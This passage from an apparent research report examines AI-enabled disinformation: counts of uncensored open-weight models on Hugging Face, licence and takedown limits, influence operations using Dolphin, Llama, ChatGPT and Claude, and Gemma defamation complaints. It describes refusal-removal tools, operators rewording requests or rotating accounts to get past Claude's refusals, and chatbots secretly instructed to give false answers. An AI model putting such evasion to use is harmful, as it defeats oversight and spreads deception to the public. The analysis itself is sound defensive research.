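Participants in the persuasion experiments had agreed to read what the chatbot wrote. Simon argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional campaigning. The saving is modest considering how little the text itself costs.

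Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters, 1.7% of whom replied. Even if everyone who replied had moved by ten points, as in the laboratory, the average shift among the voters contacted would have been 0.17 points.

Tadepalli also argues that effective AI persuasion would have shown up in the election results. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weaker evidence, since many things affect an election and Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. An advertisement made with AI is also very different from a conversation with a chatbot.

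Researchers who studied earlier campaigns were similarly sceptical. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that people overestimated AI's influence on the 2024 elections, because audiences are hard to reach and social and economic circumstances affect votes more. CREST's *Disinformation* (2025) summarises a talk by the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, who said there was little evidence that covert political campaigns had major effects or that language models were amplifying propaganda. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

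Propagandists may not be trying to change opinions. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University studied 11 stories that a Russian campaign had invented about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. They explained in an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that each story contained a word that people had hardly ever used in connection with him. For the claim that his wife had spent a million dollars on jewellery, the word was "Cartier". They counted posts on X that contained both his name and the unusual word to estimate how much of the conversation was about the story.

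On average, a story accounted for about 8% of all discussion of Zelenskyy on X in the week after it appeared. Linvill argued that drawing this much discussion can be as powerful as changing minds, since policymakers may mistake what people are talking about for what they believe. The count presumably includes posts that mocked or corrected the story, so it measures attention, not belief. It also does not show how much AI contributed. The campaign paid influencers to spread its stories, and a language model would not have replaced them.

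Getting a reader's attention is much less of an obstacle when the reader starts the conversation. A patient who asks a clinic's chatbot whether to continue chemotherapy wants to read the answer and has some reason to trust it. If the chatbot's owner had secretly instructed it to give false answers, as Modi and colleagues did in their tests, the patient would be in much the same position as a participant in the persuasion experiments, but with more at stake.

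## Counts of modified models and the limits of licences and takedowns

People who want a language model that never refuses rarely have to alter one themselves, because others have already published thousands. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, counted 3,471 such models on Hugging Face, along with 8,164 compressed copies. Some developers' licences and the rules of hosting sites such as Hugging Face forbid using models for disinformation or defamation. But a developer cannot see who breaks its licence, and a site that deletes a model cannot remove copies stored elsewhere.

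### How 10a Labs counted

The team searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They used 55 keywords associated with missing safeguards, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. This gave them 17,727 repositories, the pages that hold a model's files. GPT-5 then sorted the repositories into five groups:

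| Group | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Blends of an uncensored model with other models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| False positives | 5,367 |

An "original" here is the altered model as its maker first published it. A compressed copy stores each weight less precisely, which makes the file small enough for an ordinary computer.

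At least 1,055 accounts had produced an original, and 61% of them had published only one. At least 1,011 accounts, mostly different ones, had published compressed copies, but three of them made 52% of all the copies. The busiest made 2,905 with a partly automated process and takes requests from the public. Another of the three has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and the uncensored ones are incidental to that work.

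### Copies and growth

The 3,471 originals have 8,164 copies, an average of about 2.4 each. One producer raises this average because other accounts have made about 1,800 copies of its 192 models, or more than nine each. Without that producer, the average is 1.9.

10a Labs concludes from the average of 2.4 copies per model that removing an original does little to reduce its availability. This is true of popular models, whose copies are in other people's accounts, in several formats and on other hubs such as Ollama, but it may not be true of the rest. The average could mean that nearly every model has two or three copies, or that a minority have dozens and most have none, and 10a Labs doesn't report which. If a model has no copies, deleting its page at least removes it from public view.

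Producers published about 89 originals a month until the end of October 2025. In November, a free program automated the removal of refusals, which had previously required some knowledge of how models work internally. Over the next four and a half months, the rate rose to about 338 a month and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055.

The program accounted for a little over half of the new originals. The rest still numbered about 150 a month, well above the earlier rate. Some of these may be unlabelled products of the same program, since 10a Labs could not identify the tool behind 38% of all the originals in its study.

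### What people build with uncensored models

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. Programmers published about 30 of these a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, before the automated program existed, and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a tool that makes models easy to install. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama offers it by default. Use therefore seems to depend more on convenience than on the number of models available.

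In the study, 10a Labs rated 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The malicious category covers tools designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, and those whose content "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". The last description is loose and could include a good deal of legal material.

The study does not report disinformation as an application type. General chatbots make up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document processing 16%, and the rest include sexual roleplay and help with programming. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of how many applications spread falsehoods. Someone who wanted an article blaming sunscreen for cancer would not need a special tool, because any of the general chatbots could write it. The study cannot show how many people use them this way.

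Most of the applications probably have few users. GitHub users can "star" a project to bookmark it, and the 1,643 applications had just over 11,600 stars in total, or about seven each. But stars are a poor guide to how many people an application reaches. The code of 110 applications refers to Telegram, a messaging service where anyone can chat with an uncensored model without installing it.

Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) comes closer to measuring misinformation. It tested 20 modified models with unsafe requests, including some for election disinformation. According to 10a Labs, the modified models complied with 74.1% of the requests and unmodified ones with 19.2%. These averages also cover requests about crime and evading regulations, so the difference for election disinformation alone could be larger or smaller.

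### How far to trust the counts

Other researchers have reached different totals with different methods. Sokhansanj's keyword search found 8,608 repositories in 2025. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. These figures all indicate that the supply is large and growing.

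A keyword search finds only models whose publishers advertise the modification. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, instead traced how models on Hugging Face descend from one another and from shared training data, which can reveal an uncensored model with an innocent name. According to 10a Labs, they identified 11,000 uncensored models. The total from 10a Labs's own keyword search in March 2026 was only slightly higher, even though it included copies, blends and datasets and followed months of rapid growth, so the search probably missed many models. Lin and colleagues may also have counted too many, because they trained their software to recognise uncensored models from a small set of examples.

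10a Labs may also have overcounted. It counted repositories, so one set of weights published in three formats counts three times. GPT-5 classified each repository once, and nobody checked a sample by hand to measure GPT-5's error rate. However, the search left out private repositories and Chinese hubs such as ModelScope.

Huang (2026) says in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site hosts more than three million models. Even if all 12,360 repositories were correctly classified, they would make up about 0.4% of that total, though a propagandist needs only one uncensored model.

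### What licences forbid

Meta's (2023) licence for Llama 2 lets people use the model on condition that they follow an acceptable use policy. Anyone who passes on the model or an altered version must include a copy of the licence. Meta asks for contact details before people can download Llama 2 from its official Hugging Face page. Disputes over the licence go to California courts.

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits using the model, or letting others use it, to "intentionally deceive or mislead others". Its examples include creating or promoting disinformation, writing defamatory statements, posting fake reviews and presenting the model's output as human work. A covert influence operation would probably break several of these rules.

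The word "intentionally" excludes honest mistakes. A student at the Royal Society's event did not break the policy by asking a question to which Llama 2 answered that long COVID did not exist. The policy also does not mention removing refusals. Someone who publishes an uncensored Llama 2 may be letting others use it for banned purposes, but could reply that they published a general tool and deceived nobody.

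Meta kept the bans on disinformation and defamation for Llama 3, and they also appear in the copy of the Llama 4 terms in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences. Meta does not appear to have publicly enforced either ban against anyone running a downloaded copy, though it could have warned people privately. To enforce the bans, Meta would have to learn that a false article came from Llama and then find out who generated it. Someone who downloaded the model from another user's account may never have given Meta their name.

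Developers have also published little about enforcement in general. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) examined ten leading developers, all of which published their rules, and found that only three disclosed how they enforced them.

Many other open-weight models come with no such rules to enforce. The MIT and Apache 2.0 software licences require people to keep certain notices but do not restrict what they use the model for. Nolan reports in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon* that Z.AI promised to release GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June 2026. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss and added a separate usage policy. Alibaba has released many Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and some under its own licence. Someone who removes the refusals from an MIT-licensed model and uses it to write propaganda does not breach the licence by doing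 so, though they may break the law.

This matters more as people change which models they modify. Chinese models, mostly Qwen, were the basis for 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and about half since spring 2025. 10a Labs thinks people choose Qwen because it is widely available, and nothing in the study suggests that they are avoiding Meta's terms. However, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with acceptable use policies were gaining a larger share of downloads on Hugging Face, with most of the gain coming from models that permit any use.

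Licence conditions can also get lost as people copy a model. Park (2026), writing on a Korean forum for AI programmers, checked the catalogue of a members-only archive of open-weight models and found four compressed copies of a Qwen model listed under Apache 2.0. According to the pages the copies came from, the original model's licence applied. Anyone relying on the catalogue would not know which terms to follow.

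A licence might be more useful for removing copies than for punishing users. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Hugging Face accepts takedown notices for intellectual property. A developer could report an altered model that breached its licence without proving that anyone had used it to deceive. But whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled, and the notice would apply only to copies on Hugging Face.

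### What the hubs forbid

Hugging Face's content policy bans "intentionally deceptive" content and gives disinformation as an example, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. It also bans defamatory content. The company can delete files and suspend accounts that break these rules.

The ban is clear enough when applied to a false article. An uncensored model is harder to classify, because it contains no particular false claim and can also write fiction or answer a historian's questions about propaganda. The same problem arises with cyber attacks. Hugging Face prohibits content that attempts to generate malicious code, but Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that someone who removes a model's safeguards has not necessarily designed it to generate such code. In July 2026, the site hosted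 more than 6,500 models labelled as having no safeguards.

GitHub judges AI projects by their context, including how their makers configure, market and document them. This test is more practical for applications than for bare models. A program's purpose is clear if it comes with instructions for running hundreds of fake accounts, but a file of weights labelled "uncensored" could be meant for almost anything.

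Hugging Face's moderation relies partly on complaints. According to its *Moderation* page, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This could deter people from reporting a model built to defame them, for fear of drawing more attention to it. In July 2026 US senator Margaret Hassan wrote to the company's chief executive to ask how people could report tools that had produced intimate images of them without their consent (Hassan, 2026). The same month, AI Forensics reported in *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) that it had found evidence of moderation in only 3% of the Hugging Face applications it audited. That investigation concerned sexual images, so it is only indirect evidence about how the site handles text.

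Removals can also look arbitrary. 404 Media reported in late 2023 that Hugging Face had taken down models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but left up similar models of Joe Biden.

### What happened after removals

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an uncensored language model that its maker had openly marketed for cyber attacks. Five weeks later, Stokel-Walker found several other uncensored models in the same account, including another version of the removed model. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed only one of them.

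A larger removal affected one of the three accounts that made most of the compressed copies. Its profile and models, including 936 uncensored copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs does not say who removed them, and the owner may have done it. It asserts that copies persist elsewhere but does not count them, so the study does not examine its best test case for takedowns.

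Image models provide better evidence, because hubs have removed them in much larger numbers. Under pressure from payment companies, the image-model hub Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people, which users had used to make pornography without consent. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, but volunteers had begun saving them before the ban took effect. 404 Media found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", so a keyword search would have missed them all. A separate website helped people find them.

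About a tenth of the deleted models therefore reappeared on that one hub, and others went elsewhere. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models made for harmful purposes, describes a sudden move to a less moderated archive after Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025. The researchers counted 8,318 such models on the archive, compared with 10,678 on Civitai.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined models that people shared on the message board 4chan for making sexual images. Nearly all of the explicit ones came from a single public archive, and 63% of those had been deleted from their original hub at least once. This shows that many models remain available after deletion. The 63% figure is not the share of deleted models that remain available, because the study started from working links and so could not include models that were no longer available anywhere.

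Language models may be somewhat easier to suppress than image models. Many of the image models were small add-ons that people could quickly copy by the thousand, while the 33 entries in the archive that Park examined average 28 gigabytes each. Storing and sharing files that large takes more commitment, though a few willing people are enough to keep a popular model available.

That archive exists to preserve models before anyone deletes them. Its members share the files directly between their computers. Of its 33 entries, 23 are uncensored. On 1 December 2026, Park found that every source page was still available on Hugging Face. The archive publishes enough information for another group to restart the sharing if it closes.

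### Where action might matter

The concentration that 10a Labs found gives platforms a few places to intervene. Hugging Face could remove about half of the supply of compressed uncensored models, at least for a while, by stopping three accounts from publishing them. Ollama could stop offering the family of uncensored models behind 30% of the applications. Neither step would affect copies on private computers, but each would make uncensored models less convenient to install, and convenience appears to drive new applications.

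It is uncertain how long the effect would last, because compressing a model is routine and largely automated, so other accounts could take over. Some of the largest redistributors also compress ordinary models, and banning their accounts would inconvenience people who have no interest in uncensored ones. *From Celebrities to Anyone* recommends that hubs concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication. For language models, a hub could ask each new upload for disinformation and see whether it refuses. But the hub would then have to decide whether to reject models that comply, and the tests of unaltered models suggest that many official releases would comply.

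Hugging Face's owners will have much of the say in this, and the company may soon be sold. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.9 billion. The US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported in December that the sale had not yet closed. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to models from every developer.

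## Influence operations seen using open-weight models

Thousands of uncensored models are available to download, but the download pages do not record how people use them. Investigators who study influence operations have connected open-weight models to a network of fake American accounts on X, a chain of fake news websites run from Russia, and a Chinese law-enforcement programme that targets critics abroad. Leaked text and an operator's own remarks make the first two connections fairly secure, but the Chinese one depends on an unconfirmed claim.

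Many other operations still used ChatGPT or Claude in 2026, even though open-weight models were free. OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor how their services are used, so they find these operations far more easily than anyone can find operations that run private copies of open-weight models.

### A network of fake Americans on X

In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) traced at least 686 accounts on X that had made more than 130,000 posts since January 2024. The accounts posed as conservative Americans, with profile pictures of families, Christian symbols or Donald Trump. They supported Trump for president, took sides in several congressional races and praised a voter identification law in North Carolina. Many of their posts were about sport, probably to make the accounts look normal.

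The network only replied to other people's posts. A language model wrote each reply to suit the post it answered, so the accounts could comment on whatever was in the news. Replying also let the accounts reach people who didn't follow them, which mattered because the average account had about 24 followers, most of them apparently fake.

Mistakes in the posts revealed which models the operator was using. On 7 May 2024, one account replied to Senator Sherrod Brown by introducing itself as a language model trained by OpenAI. From June, stray notes in the posts instead mentioned Dolphin, a family of uncensored models based on other developers' open-weight models. Some notes described how a reply met the user's instructions, and others contained fragments of a standing instruction that Dolphin's creator had published to discourage refusals.

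The name and the fragments point to the same model, so this identification is about as firm as outsiders can make, but they do not show which version of Dolphin the operator ran. The evidence for an OpenAI model is weaker because models sometimes misidentify their maker.

Linvill and Warren do not establish why the operator switched. OpenAI's model may have refused too often, the company may have closed the account, or Dolphin may have been cheaper. The network's output rose sharply in mid-June, at about the time of the switch but also shortly before the televised debate between Trump and Joe Biden. In at least one leaked post, Dolphin declined to write the tweet. Once the operator had left OpenAI, only X could stop the network, and the researchers found no sign that X had suspended any of the network's accounts.

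By mid-September the posts had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about 0.04 reactions per post. But a typical post got several dozen views, so total views were probably in the millions. The network backed candidates in two Republican primaries, and both lost, though nobody knows how they would have done without it.

The posts mostly expressed opinions and rarely stated outright falsehoods. Their purpose seems to have been to make candidates look more popular than they were. A safeguard against misinformation would have caught few of them, because they deceived readers mainly about who was speaking.

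The operator remains unknown. Linvill and Warren thought the network was too large and technically accomplished to be the work of a lone enthusiast, but its focus on state primaries did not suggest a foreign government. They considered a domestic campaign possible, if not likely.

### CopyCop's private servers

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is a Russian network of websites that pose as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), Recorded Future counts more than 300 new sites between January and September 2025, most of them aimed at France and Germany. The company, which sells intelligence about online threats, judges that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them. It believes he has support from the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise and from the GRU, Russia's military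 intelligence agency. According to Recorded Future, the US Treasury and the Washington Post have linked GRU money to the servers that run Dougan's language models.

People appear to create most of CopyCop's important falsehoods. Recorded Future thinks the Center prepares the forged documents, deepfake videos and interviews with invented whistleblowers. One story used a forged letter to suggest that the Ukrainian president was paying journalists to attack Trump, and it named a real Washington Post correspondent as a key figure.

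CopyCop uses the language model to fill its sites with rewritten articles from real news outlets, with a pro-Russian slant where the subject allows, so that a site looks like a working newspaper when a false story appears on it. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's own stories or attracted any mention on social media, while the other 29 were still only publishing rewritten news.

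The division of labour is not strict. In June 2025, a CopyCop site published a false "exclusive" about leaked NATO intelligence on a huge Russian attack. The article ended with a note that "this rewrite" aimed to be clear and concise, so a model had evidently worked on this false story too.

Recorded Future identified the model from several clues:

- At a public discussion in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased. He said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles with which to fine-tune one, and mentioned an uncensored version of Llama.
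- He told French television that he ran his own models instead of paying for a commercial service. The footage showed a program on his screen that called Ollama, the tool for running downloaded models.
- A web address connected to him briefly showed the login page of a program that people use to chat with models on their own servers.
- An article on one of the fake American sites included a stray statement from the model that its knowledge ended in January 2023.

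Dougan may have been boasting, but the program on his screen and the login page fit what he said. The evidence that he privately ran a Llama model is therefore good, but the evidence for a particular version is much weaker. Recorded Future looked for a Llama model with a similar knowledge cutoff, settled on one whose training data ended in March 2023, and then picked out the two most popular uncensored versions. Models often give the wrong cutoff for themselves, and popularity does not show that Dougan chose either version. The report is also inconsistent about whether the model was Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. One of the two candidates is a Dolphin model, the same family that the network on X used.

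CopyCop has lost some credibility by running its own model. Another of its articles consisted of a generated message that the input text was unclear, followed by a request for more information. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals can damage its ability to follow instructions. The model's small size could equally be the cause, because both candidate models have only eight billion weights. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss showed that a larger model could lose its refusals and keep its general abilities.

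Meta's licence forbids using Llama for disinformation, but Meta cannot switch off the copy that CopyCop runs on a server Russian military intelligence helps to fund. The model also makes it easier for CopyCop to expand. In 2025 it opened sites in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, none of which it had used before.

### China's "cyber special operations"

The Chinese case came to light because someone with access to local models also kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an account that the company linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, this person asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan involved posting hostile comments, sending politicians complaints from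 invented foreign residents, accusing Takaichi of far-right sympathies and stirring up anger about American tariffs.

ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same person returned with a status report, clearly on the same campaign, and asked ChatGPT to polish the wording. The report matched most of the original plan and named hashtags that the operation had launched. OpenAI then found one of these hashtags in use from late October onwards on X, the art-sharing site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot. The refusal delayed the campaign by at most two weeks.

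The campaign seems to have failed. No video that OpenAI found on YouTube had more than four views, and the most popular image on Pixiv had 108. According to the user, social media companies removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign.

The user's other status reports described a much larger programme, which they called "cyber special operations". According to the reports, 300 people worked on it in one province alone, and its methods included forging American court documents and flooding social networks with false complaints about dissidents. The reports also described using AI to monitor and profile people, translate, write posts and produce internal documents. Most of this AI was apparently open-weight and ran on the programme's own computers. One monthly report mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

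OpenAI could not confirm that the experiments took place, but it matched some of the user's other claims to real activity online, including a fake obituary for a living dissident, which makes the claim about the experiments more believable. Nothing identifies which model, if any, wrote the posts about Takaichi, though OpenAI found that they did not appear to come from its own models. They could have come from a local copy of DeepSeek or Qwen, another company's chatbot, or a few of the programme's many employees. The case is therefore much weaker evidence that an open-weight model made the campaign possible than that a refusal failed to stop it, for which the evidence is good.

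### Operators who used closed models in 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group that used ChatGPT to promote the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, so the group disguised its location. It had ChatGPT write social media posts and hide any linguistic signs that the authors were Russian. The institute's website was mostly built without OpenAI's models. OpenAI checked 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

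In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had closed the accounts of two more groups. One was a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre employed local people who did not know whom they were working for and did much of its research in good faith. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. They mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The other group, which was Iranian, invented seven Western journalists and produced nearly 100 articles under their names, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI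 says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A French advertising agency had Claude write and rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites, with political positions that varied by country. One person in Bangladesh used a custom program to generate at least 300 invented news stories for rural supporters of a political party, and noted that "no one knows the news is fake." A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare pro-Russian material for a local radio station.

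Claude was used in nine operations, although it had resisted requests for misinformation better than almost any other model in the tests that compared open and closed models. This does not contradict the test results, because many of the operators' requests were for ordinary office work, such as translating an article, shortening a headline or drafting an employment contract, and the requests alone did not reveal their purpose.

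### Why free models did not win them over

None of these operators explained why they chose a closed model, so their reasons have to come from what they did with it.

Many operators wanted models to do far more than write text. An operation aimed at Malaysian voters used Claude to build software to manage about a thousand fake accounts and target all 222 parliamentary constituencies. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several social networks. A small model like the one CopyCop probably uses can rewrite a news article, but it would struggle to build and maintain a system like the one aimed at Malaysia. The largest open-weight models write much better code, but running them requires either expensive hardware or a hosting company that could also notice the abuse.

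Claude's safeguards blocked the most dangerous request in one case and softened others, but the operators could still use the service. The operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, which could have led security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The Malaysian operation met several refusals and negotiated milder wording. An actor linked to Russian state media told Claude to leave out its warnings that some claims were unverified.

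Operators could also tolerate bans. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Opening another account takes less effort than setting up a private model, and convenience seems to matter at least as much to propagandists as to the programmers who build applications on uncensored models.

The greater risk for an operator is exposure. OpenAI's August investigation started from some machine-written posts and led the company to publish details of the whole fake institute. The Chinese official exposed a secret programme that employed hundreds of people by seeking help with the wording of a report. After a case like that, a careful operator has good reason to leave closed models.

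Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that the company had seen actors move to open-source models when its safeguards or enforcement caused too much friction (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026). The article's example is a surveillance case in which Mali's government used Claude to build a system for monitoring mobile phones, but ultimately ran it locally with other models. Klein did not say how many influence operations had made the same move. Anthropic has a commercial interest in his claim because it sells a closed model that competes with open ones, but the Malian case is specific enough to give the claim some support.

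### What investigators can and cannot see

Reports from OpenAI and Anthropic cannot show whether propagandists prefer closed models. Each company examines accounts on its own service, ChatGPT or Claude, so the operations it exposes will nearly always involve its own products. Neither company would have accounts to examine if an operation used only a private copy of an open-weight model such as Qwen.

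Private use of open-weight models has been discovered because the users were careless. The network on X posted notes that its model had written to the user, Dougan showed his screen to a television crew, and the Chinese user pasted internal reports into an American chatbot. If the network on X had checked its posts before publishing them, Linvill and Warren might still have noticed the coordinated accounts, but they could not have identified the model. Better open-weight models will probably include fewer such notes in their output.

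Counts of known cases could be very misleading about which type of model is used more. As a hypothetical example, suppose that AI companies detect half of the operations that use closed models on their services, while outsiders identify the model in one of every 50 operations that run open-weight models privately. Twenty known cases with closed models would then imply 40 in total, and three known cases with open-weight models would imply 150. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so either type could be used in more operations.

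The AI companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its examples as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. And a single operator can appear in several companies' reports, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI had banned one influence operation in 2024, and the following year Anthropic exposed another run by the same actor. Adding up the cases in different reports would count that actor twice. It would also hide the most plausible pattern, that operators use whichever model suits the task, as the Chinese user did with local models for the programme and ChatGPT for the paperwork.

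AI companies and outside researchers see different parts of an influence operation. Anthropic can watch an operation while people are still building it, but its records don't show what happens after the material is published. Linvill and Warren could count reposts and likes but knew only what leaked of the operator's instructions. Investigators can combine the two kinds of evidence when an operation uses a closed model, because the company can search the internet for text it knows its model produced. No company has such records when the operator runs a private copy of a model.

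### Volume and reach

Most of the operations produced a lot of text that hardly anyone noticed. The Chinese user recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. The French agency's thousands of articles also drew little response.

A Russian content farm that used ChatGPT provides the clearest evidence of what does attract an audience. It generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Since the same model wrote both tweets at the same time, the difference in views almost certainly came from the accounts.

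Investigators often compare operations on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, with higher categories meaning wider exposure. Category 1 means that material stayed within one community on one platform, and Category 4 generally means that mainstream media picked it up.

| Operation | Model | Category | Source of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Claude | 1 | Anthropic |
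| French agency's news sites | Claude | 2 | Anthropic |
| International Burke Institute | ChatGPT | 3 (lower end) | OpenAI |
| Radio station in the Central African Republic | Claude | 4 | Anthropic |
| CopyCop | Probably an uncensored Llama 3 | Usually 3 or 4, previously 5 | Recorded Future |
| Research centre in Latin America | ChatGPT | 5 | OpenAI, as reported by Bot Mutiny |

Each company rated the operations it had investigated, so small differences between ratings mean little, but the ratings do not vary with the type of model used. The operations with the widest reach had a radio station, a group of influencers or a staffed research centre. The Category 5 operation was the first at that level that OpenAI had disrupted, and in most cases the company did not see the people behind it using ChatGPT to write campaign material.

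This suggests that open-weight models have so far added to the risk mainly by giving influence operations a source of text that no AI company can monitor or cut off, which leaves social networks and web hosts as the only companies able to intervene. The network on X was already running on what appeared to be an OpenAI model before it adopted Dolphin, and the French agency produced CopyCop's kind of output with Claude. Neither open-weight operation gained an audience by using a private model. These investigations did not test whether the resulting posts changed anyone's mind.

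### Health and climate

None of the three operations linked to open-weight models focused on health or the climate. The network on X came closest to health in May 2024, when it called the World Health Organization's proposed pandemic treaty a threat to American sovereignty and attacked three Democratic senators over it. These posts argued about the politics of a health agreement and made no false claims about medicine. It is unclear which model wrote them, because Linvill and Warren date them to May, before the switch to Dolphin in June, but list a message against the treaty among the texts that Dolphin leaked.

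In June 2025, CopyCop used a website impersonating Armenia's Green Party to falsely accuse the French nuclear company Orano of conspiring with the US government to bury nuclear waste in an Armenian national park. The story was apparently meant to damage relations between France and Armenia, but nothing shows whether a model wrote it. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes English-language posts accusing Vietnam of harming the environment in the South China Sea. The accounts behind the posts used ChatGPT and probably belonged to a Chinese operation.

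These cases therefore provide little support for the fear behind the Royal Society's test, that people would use an open-weight model to spread scientific falsehoods on a large scale, but they do not rule out such use. The investigators were mostly looking for covert political campaigns, many of them linked to governments. A trader who used a private model to write advertisements for a fake cancer cure would interest them less, and would have no OpenAI or Anthropic account whose activity could reveal the scheme.

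## Defamation incidents and lawsuits

The victim of a false accusation may come across it and will know at once that it is untrue, whereas a covert propaganda campaign can run for months before an investigator finds it. Several people have complained or sued over false accusations that chatbots wrote about them. Some of these disputes involve Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, two open-weight model families, but in each case the developer appears to have been running the model. No court appears to have decided who is liable when a downloaded copy produces defamatory text.

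### Gemma and Senator Blackburn

In autumn 2025, people could download Gemma, use it through Google's API or type questions to it in AI Studio, a Google website for AI application developers. That October, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google, partly over what Gemma had written about him, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, raised his case at a Senate hearing. Markham Erickson, a Google vice-president, replied that hallucinations (false information that a model presents as fact) were a known issue that the company was working to reduce.

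Blackburn then complained about Gemma's answer to a question about her. The answer contained a false accusation and links to news articles that supposedly supported it, but the links led to error pages and unrelated stories. She wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that this was defamation by a model Google owned and not a harmless hallucination, according to *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025), a release from her office that reprints TechCrunch's report.

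Google responded on X on Friday 31 October without mentioning the details of her letter. It said it had seen reports of non-developers asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio and had never intended the model for consumers. It removed Gemma from AI Studio but kept it available to developers through the API.

Blackburn wrote again on 21 November. By her account, Google had told her that all language models hallucinate and that removing Gemma from AI Studio was enough to reduce the risk. She disputed both points in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025), another release from her office. She argued that Google knew how to prevent such answers, because Gemini, its main consumer model, had not invented an accusation when asked the same question, and that it had released Gemma without the necessary safeguards. She also wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma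 and that developers had already used its weights in hundreds of applications. The 200 million figure is probably the number of downloads, not people, since one developer may download the same model many times.

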